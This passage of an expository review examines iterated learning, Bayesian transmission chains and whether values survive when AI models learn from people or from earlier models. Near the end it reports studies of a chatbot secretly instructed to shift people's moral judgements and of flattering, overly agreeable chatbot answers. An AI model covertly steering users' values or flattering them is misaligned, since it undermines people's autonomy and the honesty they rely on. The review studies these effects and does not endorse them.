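| 5 | 0.033 | 0.959 | 0.85 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.99 | about 290 |

In all four rows, the long-run probability of B is 0.2. But with ten cases per learner, a chain that holds B takes more than 500 learners on average to leave it. Developers are unlikely to train that many generations of models on one another, so the theorem's long-run result would have little practical importance in this example.

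However, the cases have to be informative. If each learner sees one case and only one case in ten distinguishes the norms, the second eigenvalue falls to 0.053. A chain that starts at B has only a 0.24 probability of still holding B after a single learner. A value that people hold firmly but rarely have occasion to display can therefore be lost almost at once.

Some values are matters of degree, such as how much weight to give strangers relative to family. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, analysed learners who estimate a quantity of this kind from m observations. On average, each step leaves a fraction c of the distance from the prior's mean:

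c = 1 / (1 + σ² / (m × σ₀²))

Here σ² is the variance of the teacher's behaviour around the value it holds, and σ₀² is the variance of the prior. If σ² is four times σ₀², c is 0.5 with four observations and 0.91 with 40. After five learners, about 3% of the original distance remains with four observations and 62% with 40.

Extra data protect a value of this kind much less than they protect a choice between separate norms. Halving the distance to the prior takes about seven learners with 40 observations and about 70 with 400, so the number of learners grows roughly in proportion to the data. In the two-norm example, going from one case to ten multiplied the number of learners by more than 250. A teacher who holds B rarely produces ten cases that look like A, but every estimate of a quantity is slightly off, and the prior pulls each one in the same direction.

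Griffiths and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data by having 135 people learn how the length of one bar on a screen depended on the length of another. People find it easiest to learn that both bars grow together, but the first person in each chain saw examples in which one shrank as the other grew. When each person saw four examples, all five chains switched to the easier relation within ten people. With 40 different examples, only two of five had switched after 11 people. Two of five also switched when each person saw four examples ten times each. The researchers suggest that people may have perceived or remembered the repeated examples slightly differently each time. With five chains in each group, a modest benefit from variety would have been hard to detect.

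### Chains that cannot leave a state

The theorem fails when a chain can enter a state but never leave it. Griffiths and Kalish call such a state a sink. If the norms disagree in every case and nobody slips, a single case reveals the teacher's norm with certainty. Both norms are then sinks, and the chain keeps the one it started with, whatever the prior. Even a tiny chance of a slip or an uninformative case makes the chain drift again, though perhaps very slowly.

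Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, which people can't do with one another's values. The copy has the same values as the original because it didn't have to learn them again, so no prior could influence them. Drift toward the prior is a danger only when a new model learns from an old one's behaviour. However, exact copying preserves mistaken values as reliably as good ones.

A value can also be permanently absent from a chain if the learners give it a prior of zero. If the prior is very small, the theorem predicts an equally small share in the long run, although learners can pass the value on for some time when the cases they see are informative.

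### How learners choose, and what they assume about mistakes

Ferdinand and Zuidema, in *An experiment in iterated function learning*, state that for repeated learning to converge to the prior, learners must follow Bayes' rule perfectly, know exactly how hypotheses give rise to data, and sample from the posterior. If any of these conditions fails, the outcome also depends on how the data relate to the hypotheses and how learners choose among them.

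Suppose, for instance, that learners in the two-norm example expect teachers to slip 10% of the time, but teachers slip only 2% of the time. The long-run share of A rises from 80% to 89%, because learners dismiss too much good evidence for B. If teachers instead slip 30% of the time, the share falls to 69%, because learners treat too many slips as intended. A learner that treats people's considered exceptions as errors also overestimates how often people slip, so a chain of such learners would exaggerate its own bias.

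Changing how learners choose has a larger effect. A maximising learner always picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, rather than sampling one. This gives it the best chance of picking the teacher's hypothesis. In the two-norm example, a case that fits B gives B a posterior of 0.69, so a maximising learner chooses B. After a case that fits A, it chooses A, so its prior never affects the choice. Since teachers of either norm slip 10% of the time, learners are as likely to switch from A to B as from B to A, and the chain ends at 50% A instead of the 80% reached with sampling.

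If the prior for A rises to 0.95, the posterior for A is still 0.68 after a case that fits B, so every learner in the chain chooses A whatever it sees. The learners' bias has no effect on the chain's end point until the prior passes 0.9, where it exactly offsets the evidence from one case. Above that value, the bias alone determines the end point.

When a case is uninformative because it fits both norms, a maximising learner always chooses the norm with the higher prior, however slight the difference. If half of the cases are uninformative, the chain ends at 92% A, and if nine in ten are, it ends at 99%. These figures are the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9, so learners who favour equal shares by 51 to 49 end up in the same place as learners who favour them by 89 to 11.

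In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found the same exaggeration in a richer model. Their simulated languages assigned each of four meanings to one of four classes, and a language was fully regular if it put all the meanings in the same class. The prior favoured regularity only weakly. Each fully regular language was 1.7 times as probable as each fully irregular one, and the four fully regular languages together had 2.3% of the prior probability. In the long run, maximising learners used a fully regular language 58% of the time when each learner saw ten examples, and 84% when each saw only three.

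A tighter bottleneck therefore changes only the speed of the drift for sampling learners, but for maximising learners it also changes the end point. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reports that for maximising learners, the existence of a bias matters but its strength makes no difference. So a researcher can't conclude that people are strongly disposed to learn a value just because nearly everyone in a population holds it.

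An exception to a value, such as permission to lie in certain circumstances, is like an irregular form in a language. Dowman and colleagues also made some meanings more common than others, and found that the common ones kept irregular forms more often. They compare this to English, where the ten most common verbs all have irregular past tenses. An exception that people use daily, such as polite untruths about a gift, could likewise survive a tight bottleneck. But how often an exception arises is a poor guide to how much it matters. Permission to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding comes up so rarely that most learners would never see it, and a chain of learners could easily reduce the value to "never lie".

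Whether a given learner samples or maximises is an empirical question. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people often match their choices to probabilities, as sampling learners do, and that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, can be interpreted as a form of maximising. That interpretation applies to how training chooses the weights, and a trained model may still sample when it writes its answers.

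### Several teachers

Children learn from many people, and language models learn from text written by millions. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated a very large population with two languages. Sampling learners saw several utterances, each from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. The learners' prior probability for the first language was 0.6, and speakers made errors 5% of the time.

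When learners got all their data from one teacher, 60% of the population ended up speaking the first language, as the theorem predicts. With three utterances from separate teachers, one language took over almost completely. This was the first language if more than about 45% of the population spoke it at the start, and otherwise the second, despite its lower prior.

This happens because the learners assume that all their data come from a single language, when the data actually come from more than one. If two utterances fit the first language and one fits the second, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1 in favour of the first, although the utterances split only 2 to 1. The more common language therefore increases its lead in every generation.

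More data make this exaggeration worse. When the languages started with equal numbers of speakers and the first had a prior of just 0.51, it ended with 55% of the population if learners saw two utterances, 98% if they saw three and nearly 100% if they saw five. For maximising learners with one teacher, by contrast, scarce data exaggerated the bias. In a larger version of Smith's model with 27 languages, some languages with a fairly high prior even ended up rarer than those with the lowest prior.

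Smith warns that his learners are unrealistic because they have to settle on a single language and don't realise that their teachers may differ. In a 2010 paper, David Burkett and Thomas Griffiths allowed learners to acquire several languages. If the learners expected strongly enough that their teachers spoke different languages, the population again reflected the prior, as a single chain does.

Having several teachers can preserve the majority's values even when the learners' bias runs against them. A machine that learned from a community where 90% of people share by need could keep that norm even if its prior mildly favoured equal shares. But it would lose the minority's norm, along with the information that people disagree. A learner that models its teachers as different people can preserve the disagreement, but its prior then regains influence over what it learns. Language models are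 trained to continue text by writers with opposing views, which encourages them to represent several sets of values at once. If developers then train a model to give everyone the same answer, it is in much the same position as Smith's learners.

### Selection of what is useful

So far, this section has described learners who copy every teacher equally often. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (2013) distinguishes forces in cultural evolution that affect whom people interact with, which resemble natural selection, from forces that affect what people pass on when they interact, which resemble mutation. A learner's prior is a force of the second kind. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (2018) predicts that both kinds act on language, where forms spread if they are easy to learn, easy to produce or useful for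 communication.

Griffiths and Kalish show how selection enters the mathematics. Let p_i be the share of the population that holds hypothesis i, q_ij the chance that a learner whose teacher holds j adopts i, and f_j the fitness of j, meaning how often learners copy its holders. When the population has settled,

p_i = Σ_j q_ij × p_j × f_j / φ

where φ is the average fitness. If every f_j is the same, the equation gives the prior again for sampling learners. In the two-norm example, suppose learners copy people who share by need twice as often as people who share equally, perhaps because the first group is more respected. With one informative case per learner, the long-run share of B rises from 20% to 39%. With five cases per learner, it rises to 94%.

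Accurate learning thus makes selection more powerful. The prior influences a population through learners' errors, and learners make fewer errors when they have more data. Selection happens whenever people copy some norms more often than others, even if they copy without error, and these differences compound over generations.

Whether selection helps transmit a value faithfully depends on what it rewards. If developers train new models mainly on the answers that users rate highly, values that please users will spread even if the models' prior disfavors them. Honesty might spread on questions where users can check the answer, but decline where they prefer flattery. Selection can keep a chain of learners from converging on their prior, but the chain then settles on whatever is copied most often, which may not be what the original people valued.

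### Whether anything plays the part of the world

When people talk about objects, each new learner can see the objects too. *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) argues that this changes the outcome of iterated learning. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, a language determines what people say about an event but implies nothing about which events are likely, so a learner can't infer anything about the language from the events alone. Perfors and Navarro dropped this assumption. A learner that sees many very small and very large objects, and none in between, may expect a language with words for "small" and "large" before it hears anyone speak.

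Under this assumption, the chain no longer ends at the prior, P(h). It ends approximately at

π(h) = Σ_x P(h | x) × Q(x)

Here x is a set of events that a learner might see, Q(x) is how often the world produces it, and P(h | x) is the learner's probability for h after seeing the events but before hearing any language. The derivation requires each learner to see a representative sample of the world. A learner that sees no events has only its prior. Perfors and Navarro argue that the events cannot simply count as part of the prior, because Griffiths and Kalish's proof requires all learners to share the same prior, and different learners see different events.

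They tested the idea with people who learned made-up words for 36 squares, which varied in size and in shade from black to white. In one version, the sizes fell into two separate groups, and in another the shades did. Each version had two chains of 20 people, and the first person in each chain learned a random word for every square. By the end, the words divided the squares mainly by size in the first version and mainly by shade in the second. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the final languages scored about 0.7 for the division that suited their own set of squares and less than 0.1 for the other. When neither size nor shade fell into groups, the languages followed neither division. Each version had only two chains, but the effect was large and appeared in both.

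In the two-norm example, suppose each learner also sees for itself how much people's needs differ, and this evidence favours sharing by need by 8 to 1. Before seeing any teacher, each learner then gives B a probability of 0.2 × 8 / (0.2 × 8 + 0.8), or 67%, and the chain settles there instead of at 20%. The evidence can outweigh the prior in the long run because every learner sees it, whereas the first teacher's behaviour enters the chain only once.

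It is less clear what could stop a chain of learners from drifting toward their prior for values in general. Some values rest partly on factual beliefs, which evidence can correct. A community that fears strangers because it believes they carry disease may change its norms about them when it learns that they don't. But two learners who agree on every fact about needs and harvests can still disagree about how to share food. Philosophers dispute whether there are moral facts that could settle such a disagreement. Even if there are, they would have to affect what learners observe to prevent the drift.

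The consequences of living by a value may also affect whether people keep it. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025) counts values as part of culture, and describes an influential proposal that humans evolved culture because it lets a population adapt to a new environment much faster than natural selection does. If so, a value that regularly leads to disaster should eventually lose followers. But this is also a form of selection, and it favours values that help a group survive or expand. A community could prosper by exploiting its neighbours, and that success would reinforce a value that the original people rejected.

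For a machine meant to learn human values, people are the closest equivalent to Perfors and Navarro's squares. After the first model is trained, people can still judge new cases and object to bad answers. Suppose the original community holds B, and each learner sees one informative case from its teacher and one directly from that community. If learners treat both as evidence about the same norm, the long-run share of B rises from 20% to 57%. With three cases from the community and one from the teacher, it rises to 93%, even though the learners' prior still favours A by 4 to 1.

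These figures assume that the community keeps its own norm while supplying the new cases. People who talk with the models every day may start to adopt the models' values, and their later judgements would then carry the learners' prior back into the chain. The new cases must also be informative. Judgements about meals where everyone is equally hungry, for example, would leave the chain at the learners' prior.

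## Chains in which learners have different biases

People now learn from machines that learned from people, and some of what those people write becomes training data for later machines. The learners in such a chain have different priors, so Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, which assumes one shared prior, does not predict where the chain settles. In *When extremists win* (2018), Navarro, Perfors and colleagues used four sets of simulations and an experiment to study chains of this kind. They found that the chain often does not settle at the average of the priors, because learners with stronger biases have disproportionate influence.

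### How a stubborn minority can set the end point

In the first simulation, learners pass on a grammatical rule that applies to only some sentences. Each learner sees ten sentences from the previous one, estimates how often the rule applies, and produces ten sentences of its own. Weakly biased learners have a prior equivalent to having already seen three sentences, two of which followed the rule, so they start out expecting it to apply 67% of the time. Strongly biased learners have a prior equivalent to having seen 11 sentences, one of which followed the rule, so they start out expecting 9%.

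Chains of only weakly biased learners settle at following the rule 67% of the time, and chains of only strongly biased learners settle at 9%, as the theorem predicts. A chain with an equal mixture settles at 27%, below the average prior of 38%. In the mixed chain, the weakly biased learners' rate falls from 67% to 36%, while the strongly biased learners' rate rises only from 9% to 17.5%.

A short calculation gives the same figures. On average,

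share a learner produces = k × μ + (1 − k) × share the learner saw

Here μ is the share the learner expected beforehand, and k measures how far the learner pulls back towards that expectation. If the prior is worth s sentences and the learner sees n, then k = s / (s + n). That is 3/13, or 0.23, for the weakly biased learners and 11/21, or 0.52, for the strongly biased ones. If each type makes up a proportion p of the learners, the chain settles at

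Σ (p × k × μ) / Σ (p × k)

A group's influence is therefore its size multiplied by the strength of its bias. In the equal mixture, the strongly biased learners have 69% of the influence, so the weighted average is 0.31 × 67% + 0.69 × 9% = 27%.

A small minority of very stubborn learners can strongly influence a whole population. Navarro and colleagues simulated a population in which 95% of learners had no preference about the rule and a weak prior, equivalent to having seen two sentences. The other 5% had a prior equivalent to having seen 101 sentences, 100 of which followed the rule. The population ended up following the rule almost 80% of the time. The unbiased majority pulled only weakly towards 50% and otherwise passed on whatever it received, including what came from the minority.

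The minority has more influence when each learner sees more data. For this population, the formula gives 61% if each learner sees ten sentences and 78% if each sees 100. Extra data helps preserve what the first teacher taught when all learners share a prior, but in a mixed chain it also makes the flexible learners better at copying the stubborn ones. Navarro and colleagues found the same effect in a separate simulation of two groups estimating a quantity.

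With maximising learners, the 5% minority led to almost complete adoption of the rule within 100 steps. An unbiased maximising learner adopts exactly the proportion it saw, so its k is zero and nothing in the majority counteracts the drift.

If everyone's bias is equally strong, the formula reduces to the ordinary average, which Navarro and colleagues think is why Ferdinand and Zuidema had earlier found no systematic distortion in mixed chains. When Navarro and colleagues let biases vary continuously across a population, the average shifted substantially only if the most extreme learners were also the most confident and no equally confident learners leaned the other way. So a machine with strong preferences would have more influence over values that people hold loosely than over those that many people refuse to give up.

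The distortion of one trait is also hard to predict from the distortion of another. In a simulation of learners sorting objects into two categories, mixing different learners barely changed the average preference for grouping similar objects together but greatly changed the preference for categories of unequal size. This happened even though the same setting in the model produced both preferences. Finding that one human value had been preserved in a chain that included machines would therefore be weak evidence that others had been.

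### Learners who overrate their sources

A chain can exaggerate a bias even if all its learners share one prior and follow Bayes' rule. Navarro and colleagues imagine 12 jurors who vote in turn, each after seeing the previous vote. Every juror starts out 60% confident that the plaintiff should win and treats the previous vote as evidence that is right 90% of the time, even though the previous juror heard the same trial.

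After a vote for the defendant, the next juror switches to the plaintiff with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or 0.143. After a vote for the plaintiff, the next juror switches to the defendant with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.54), or 0.069. The long-run share of votes for the plaintiff is 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.069), or about 67%. The jurors count the trial evidence twice, once directly and once through their neighbour's vote. They also tend to vote as a block, so the panel looks far more certain than any juror is.

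Navarro and colleagues then replaced half of these jurors with others who ignored the notepad and had a 40% prior for the plaintiff. The average prior was 50%, but the plaintiff's share dropped below 45%, so the jurors who ignored the notepad had more effect on the outcome than those who used it.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a moral question may be in the same position as the first group. The chatbot learned from the writing of people with similar views, so its agreement supports their view much less than an independent judgement would.

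### An experiment with Australians and Americans

To see whether real people produce this imbalance, Navarro and colleagues asked participants who would be Prime Minister after the 2016 Australian election. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired leaders, John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of Britain. In one version, 38 Americans and 42 Australians gave each name a probability. The Australians gave Turnbull 47% and Shorten 35% on average, while the Americans spread their answers almost evenly.

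Another 320 people, 196 of them American, answered after reading that a friend who followed Australian politics closely, but had been drinking, recommended one of the four names. The researchers chose the name at random. About 60% of the Americans took the advice. The Australians mostly ignored it, and 58% of their answers were Turnbull.

The researchers used these answers to simulate chains in which each person's choice became the advice for the next. This is a fair substitute for a live chain because each answer depended only on the advice, not on when it was given. In an all-American chain, people chose Brown 42% of the time and Turnbull 30%. Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up 10% to 20% of the chain. When Australians made up 90%, the remaining Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time. The Australians' answers changed much less as the mixture varied.

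Deferring to the stubborn group was sensible here, since the Australians knew more. But a group's influence depends on how little its members change their minds, whatever their reason, so an equally stubborn group that was entirely wrong would have had the same effect on the Americans. Learners who can judge whom to trust might avoid this, though Navarro and colleagues report that in their early work on such learners, groups often broke away and communicated only among themselves.

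### Putting machines into human chains

Two experiments inserted machines into chains of human learners, with very different results. The first, reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), involved 177 participants. They had 15 seconds to plan a route of eight moves through a network of six nodes, where each move won or lost between 20 and 140 points. People tend to dismiss any route that begins with a large loss, even if it leads to larger gains. The researchers chose 400 networks in which this habit helps and 400 in which it hurts.

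The researchers set up two chains of eight players for each network, 1,600 chains in all. Each player watched the previous player's route, saw its score, and then entered a route. One chain was entirely human. In the other, the second player was an algorithm with the opposite habit of exploring routes that began with losses. The researchers tuned it to perform about as well as a person and didn't tell participants which routes came from it.

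In the networks where avoiding losses lowered the score, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected from the human-only chains. The next person gained about 13 points, which could be due to chance, and later players gained nothing measurable. At equal scores, people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from other people. Since they didn't know the source, they must have been reacting to the routes themselves. People also copied routes with large losses less often in the human-only chains.

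As Brinkmann and colleagues point out, a single unusual player would eventually lose its influence in any chain of this kind. The human habit only made this happen sooner. When they simulated chains in which algorithms appeared at random throughout, performance settled between that of purely human and purely algorithmic chains and stayed there. This matters for language models because people consult them repeatedly.

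In the second experiment, the machines' discovery often lasted. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues published the experiment in August 2026 as *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. They organised 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human, and the other 15 included three machines in the first generation. Players made ten moves through a network whose links were worth from −50 to 400 points. They could reach the 400-point links only after taking three losses of 50. A player who always avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points, while the best route earned up to 2,650.

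The machines learned to accept the early losses by practising on 1,000 networks, which took about five minutes. Of the 600 people in human-only populations, one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people in every later generation used it. In the other six, it spread to at least one person at first and then disappeared. The first generation that could learn from the machines outscored its human-only counterpart by 405 points on average, and the last generation, four steps from the machines, still did so by 229 points.

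Every player faced new networks, so copying a particular route would not have been enough. In each later generation of the mixed populations, between 30% and 50% of the people also described the strategy in writing, although nobody in the next generation would read their descriptions.

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery can last if people rarely find it unaided, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. Their pilot tests illustrate the first two conditions. People found simple strategies without help, but couldn't reliably pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves.

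The third condition probably accounts for much of the contrast with the 2022 result. Players in the later experiment saw the average scores of five people or machines from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They picked the highest scorer 86.7% of the time, and in the first generation that could choose, 90% picked a machine. Players in the 2022 chains also saw a score, but they had only one predecessor and saw only one solution. The designs differ in other ways, including the number of machines and the amount of practice, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of choice. A simulation in a 2025 version of the study, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, comes closer to isolating it. In that simulation, the machines' lasting effect disappeared when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer.

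### Why a value differs from a winning strategy

Everyone in these experiments wanted points, which the researchers converted into money. The machines changed people's views about how to earn points, and the score showed whether the new method was better. People who disagree about values often disagree about what should count as a good result, so there may be no score that both sides accept.

As with the two norms for sharing food, people can agree on all the facts about a machine's choices and still disagree about whether it chose well. Someone who ranks loyalty to friends first has no reason to learn from a machine that ranks fairness to strangers higher.

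A value's effects can take years to appear and have many other causes, even when everyone cares about those effects. In simulations for the 2026 study, Brinkmann and colleagues found that good strategies failed to spread or last when they were hard to pass on, especially if rewards were very noisy or learners were insensitive to differences in performance. So an unfamiliar value that a machine introduced once would tend to fade, as the algorithm's routes did in 2022. Values with quick, visible benefits, such as keeping promises to regular trading partners, are more like strategies and could spread in the same way.

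Without a score, people choose whom to learn from on other grounds, such as confidence or convenience, and a machine could do well on these without having better values. A visible payoff can also mislead. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people may leave some effective strategies unexplored for good ethical reasons. Thomas Eisenmann, one of the lead researchers, suggests in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), that people can gain new skills from machine discoveries that they can understand. However, understanding a machine's value is not by itself a reason to adopt it.

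### Which side moves the other

Under the formula for mixed chains, the machines' influence depends partly on how responsive they are to what they see. Suppose people's prior leads them to put fairness above loyalty in 20% of hard cases, and machines' prior leads them to do so in 80%. People are fairly responsive, with a k of 0.05, and machines make up 10% of the learners. If the machines are rigid, with a k of 0.5, the chain settles at about 52%, whereas a chain of people alone would settle at 20%. If the machines are more responsive than people, with a k of 0.01, the mixed chain settles at about 21%.

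In the second case the machines' prior is just as unlike the human one, but it does almost no harm to human values in this calculation because data easily override it. This protection weakens as machines become more common. If the responsive machines made up 90% of the learners, the chain would settle at 59%.

Some measurements suggest that language models easily change their positions within a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues had 266 people consider one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement, while others debated a chatbot that had taken a position. People's opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's position shifted substantially towards theirs. Both sides moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant.

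*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in a task without opinions. Pairs of players learned made-up words for coloured shapes, then used them to tell each other which picture to choose. There were 15 human pairs, 15 pairs of language models and 15 pairs with one of each. Models playing together reused the same word for different pictures more often than people did, and their words were longer. In the mixed pairs, word length and variety were closer to the human pattern, even though nine of the 15 people thought their partner was human and so had no reason to adjust for a machine.

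This kind of flexibility may not last beyond the conversation, because the model in that experiment adapted to its instructions without any change to its weights. Unless a model keeps a memory of earlier conversations, it starts the next one with the same preferences as before. Across many conversations, it then resembles the jurors who ignored the notepad, until its developers retrain it. How far retraining can change its preferences depends on the strength of its learned prior.

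Influence in the other direction is measurable too. Rahman, Sadek and Desai studied it with Schwartz's values questionnaire in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026). They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any value. The other participants read a fixed set of AI-written considerations.

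Compared with the readers, people who talked to any of the three models gave more priority to personal concerns, especially achievement and power, relative to social ones such as tradition and care for others, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. This difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. Participants' values also didn't become detectably more alike. But a brief shift could still reach other people, because the advice participants wrote retained words and ideas from their conversations.

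The effects of deliberate persuasion appear to last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgements. The judgements moved by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the effect had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. Conversations with a control chatbot didn't change judgements. The participants didn't notice the attempt at persuasion. However, the sample is small, and judgements about particular scenarios are narrower than values.

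*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports that, across experiments with 1,401 people, AI systems amplified biases in human judgements, and people who interacted with those systems became more biased themselves. The effect was larger than when people interacted with other people, partly because of how participants perceived the AI. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports similar amplification of stereotypes in several groups of English-speaking adults, using simulated AI responses to pictures of white men and women.

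A machine that defers to its users too readily creates a related problem. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026; cited in the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*) found that flattering, overly agreeable answers made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair the relationship. People also trusted such systems more.

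## Transmission experiments with people

Griffiths and Kalish proved their theorem for ideal Bayesian learners, and people may not learn that way. In 2007, Griffiths, Kalish and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky tested the theorem's prediction in the laboratory. A participant saw a horizontal bar, guessed the height of a vertical one, and then learned the right answer. After 50 such trials, the participant made 50 guesses without correction, half of them for bars that had not appeared in training. These guesses became the training examples for the next participant in the chain. Earlier experiments had shown that people most easily learn that the two bars grow together, so the chains should end with that relation whatever the first participant saw.

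The experiment had 32 chains of nine students each. In eight chains, the first student saw bars that grew together. In another eight, one bar shrank as the other grew. Eight more began with a U-shaped curve, and the last eight with lengths paired at random. In 28 of the 32 chains, the students settled within a few steps on a relation in which the bars grew together. Three chains settled on the opposite relation, and one had not settled after nine students.

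The exceptions are compatible with the theorem, because if the prior gives the opposite relation some probability, a few chains should hold it at any moment. But the counts are a poor measure of the prior. Nine learners may be too few for a chain to become independent of its starting point. The counts may also exaggerate a slight preference if people choose the most probable relation instead of sampling from the posterior.

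### A stereotype from random data

*Iterated learning reveals stereotypes of facial trustworthiness* (Uddenberg, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) replaced the bars, which carry no social meaning, with computer-generated faces that ranged from very untrustworthy-looking to very trustworthy-looking. Participants learned what percentage of a dollar each person pictured had supposedly shared with a partner. They practised on 30 faces with feedback, then answered for 30 faces without feedback, half of them new. These answers trained the next participant. The researchers used the same four kinds of starting relation, with ten chains of ten people for each.

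In the chains that began with random pairs, the average correlation between trustworthy looks and generosity was about 0.27 over the first three people and 0.66 over the last three. In the chains that began with the most trustworthy-looking people sharing the least, it rose from about −0.73 to −0.14. After ten people, most of the original pattern was gone from those chains, but the stereotype had not yet replaced it. Uddenberg and colleagues expect that it would have in longer chains.

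Participants might simply have matched larger numbers with larger values of whatever they saw, as they did with the bars. To check this, the researchers ran 60 more chains from random data and asked half the participants how much each person had kept rather than shared. These participants came to link trustworthy faces with smaller numbers. The correlation was about −0.43 over the last three participants in each chain, compared with 0.39 for the question about sharing. So the chains were moving towards a belief that people with trustworthy faces are more generous.

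The participants were all American, and most of the faces looked white. The researchers also excluded anyone whose answers had much more or much less structure than the examples they had learned from, so the chains leave out abrupt changes. Within those limits, the random chains show how a group can acquire a belief that none of its members had evidence for. Each person's answers shifted slightly towards what they expected, and the next person learned the shifted answers as facts. Such a stereotype is a belief, not a value, but it affects whom people trust. A machine trained on the last participants' answers would correctly learn the stereotype as a regularity in human judgement.

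### How advice becomes a prohibition

The experiments closest to the transmission of values concern rules about what people ought to do. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) ask where such rules come from. They propose that a group can turn practical advice into a prohibition without anyone intending it, through one bias in how people teach and another in how they learn.

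The bias in teaching is a preference for brevity. Someone who knows that certain berries are poisonous can say "Don't eat the berries because they are poisonous", or only "Don't eat the berries". The short version still protects the listener, so a teacher in a hurry loses little by choosing it. But the listener can't pass on a reason the teacher left out. If one in five teachers who know the reason omits it in each generation, 41% of people will still know it after four generations, and 11% after ten.

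The bias in learning concerns how people interpret a bare command. "Don't approach rattlesnakes" is advice, whereas "Don't hit your brother" is a rule, and a child who breaks it can expect punishment. A learner who hears "Don't dax!" without knowing what daxing is can't tell whether it is advice or a rule. The interpretation therefore depends on the learner's prior, which Partington and colleagues suggest favours the rule. Their account works whether this preference comes from a specialised mental faculty or from learning in general.

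Five studies tested the account with 3,688 people. Participants read about an island with two kinds of creature, blue Hibbles and yellow Glerks. In one version of Study 1, they read that it is unsafe for Glerks to eat purple berries because the berries are poisonous to them. Other versions warned against swimming in purple rivers, climbing purple trees, sleeping next to purple bushes or entering purple caves. Participants imagined that they were Glerk parents and wrote down what they would tell their child. They then rated statements about the action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Each participant in the next generation read one of these messages, chosen at random, instead of the original text. The analysis covered 3,039 participants, after excluding those who failed an attention check or wrote nothing about the action.

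Over four generations, more and more of the messages were bare commands. The original text mentioned no rule or punishment, but agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48, in a separate group that rated the original text without writing anything, to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Participants still agreed that the action was unsafe, although fewer of them had read why.

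The size of the change is modest. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the first group was already undecided about whether the action was forbidden, and the last group leaned only slightly towards expecting punishment. The other studies changed the first text or the listener, and most of them produced larger shifts:

| Study | What the first participants read | Average change per generation in "forbidden" | Average change per generation in "punished" |
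|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An action is unsafe for Glerks | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| 2 | Glerks dislike purple berries and find them "icky" | +0.64 | +0.52 |
| 3 | Purple berries are unsafe for Hibbles | +0.63 | +0.48 |
| 4 | Glerks are not allowed to eat purple berries | −0.21 | no clear change |
| 5 | As in Study 1, but participants teach a newcomer instead of a child | +0.26 | +0.25 |

Study 2 shows that the process can start without a danger. It also gives the best evidence about the mechanism, because enough participants received each type of message for the researchers to compare them. Those who read a bare command rated the berries 1.25 points more forbidden than those who read a command with a reason. Chance determined which message each participant read, so the messages themselves probably caused the difference. The reasons also shifted from taste to safety, as agreement that the berries were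 unsafe rose from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth.

In Study 3, the berries were poisonous only to Hibbles, but the participants still spoke as Glerk parents. At first they saw no rule for Glerks, rating the statement that the berries were forbidden to Glerks at 1.39. The sensible moral lesson would have been not to give the berries to Hibbles, but bare commands of that kind made up only 4% of the first generation's messages and 3% of the fourth's. Bare commands telling Glerks themselves not to eat the berries rose from 9% to 44%, as a fact about Hibbles' welfare turned into a restriction on Glerks.

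Study 4 began with the prohibition and gave no reason for it. Most messages remained bare commands, though their share fell from 91% to 63%, and the fourth generation still rated how forbidden the berries were at 4.93. Some participants inferred that the berries must be unsafe and told the next generation so. People can therefore supply a reason for a bare command, but they cannot know whether it is the original one.

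If these chains converged as the theorem predicts, advice and prohibition would eventually produce the same ratings. The ratings moved closer together, rising in Study 1 and falling slightly in Study 4, but were still 0.6 points apart after four generations. Chains this short can show which way ratings drift, but not where they would settle.

Partington and colleagues list further limits. All their participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, and the groups were invented. Each learner knew nothing beforehand and met the teacher only once, whereas real learners can ask questions, hear conflicting advice and decide how much authority a speaker has. The studies covered only prohibitions, so they do not show whether a duty to help others could arise in the same way.

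### Moral stories

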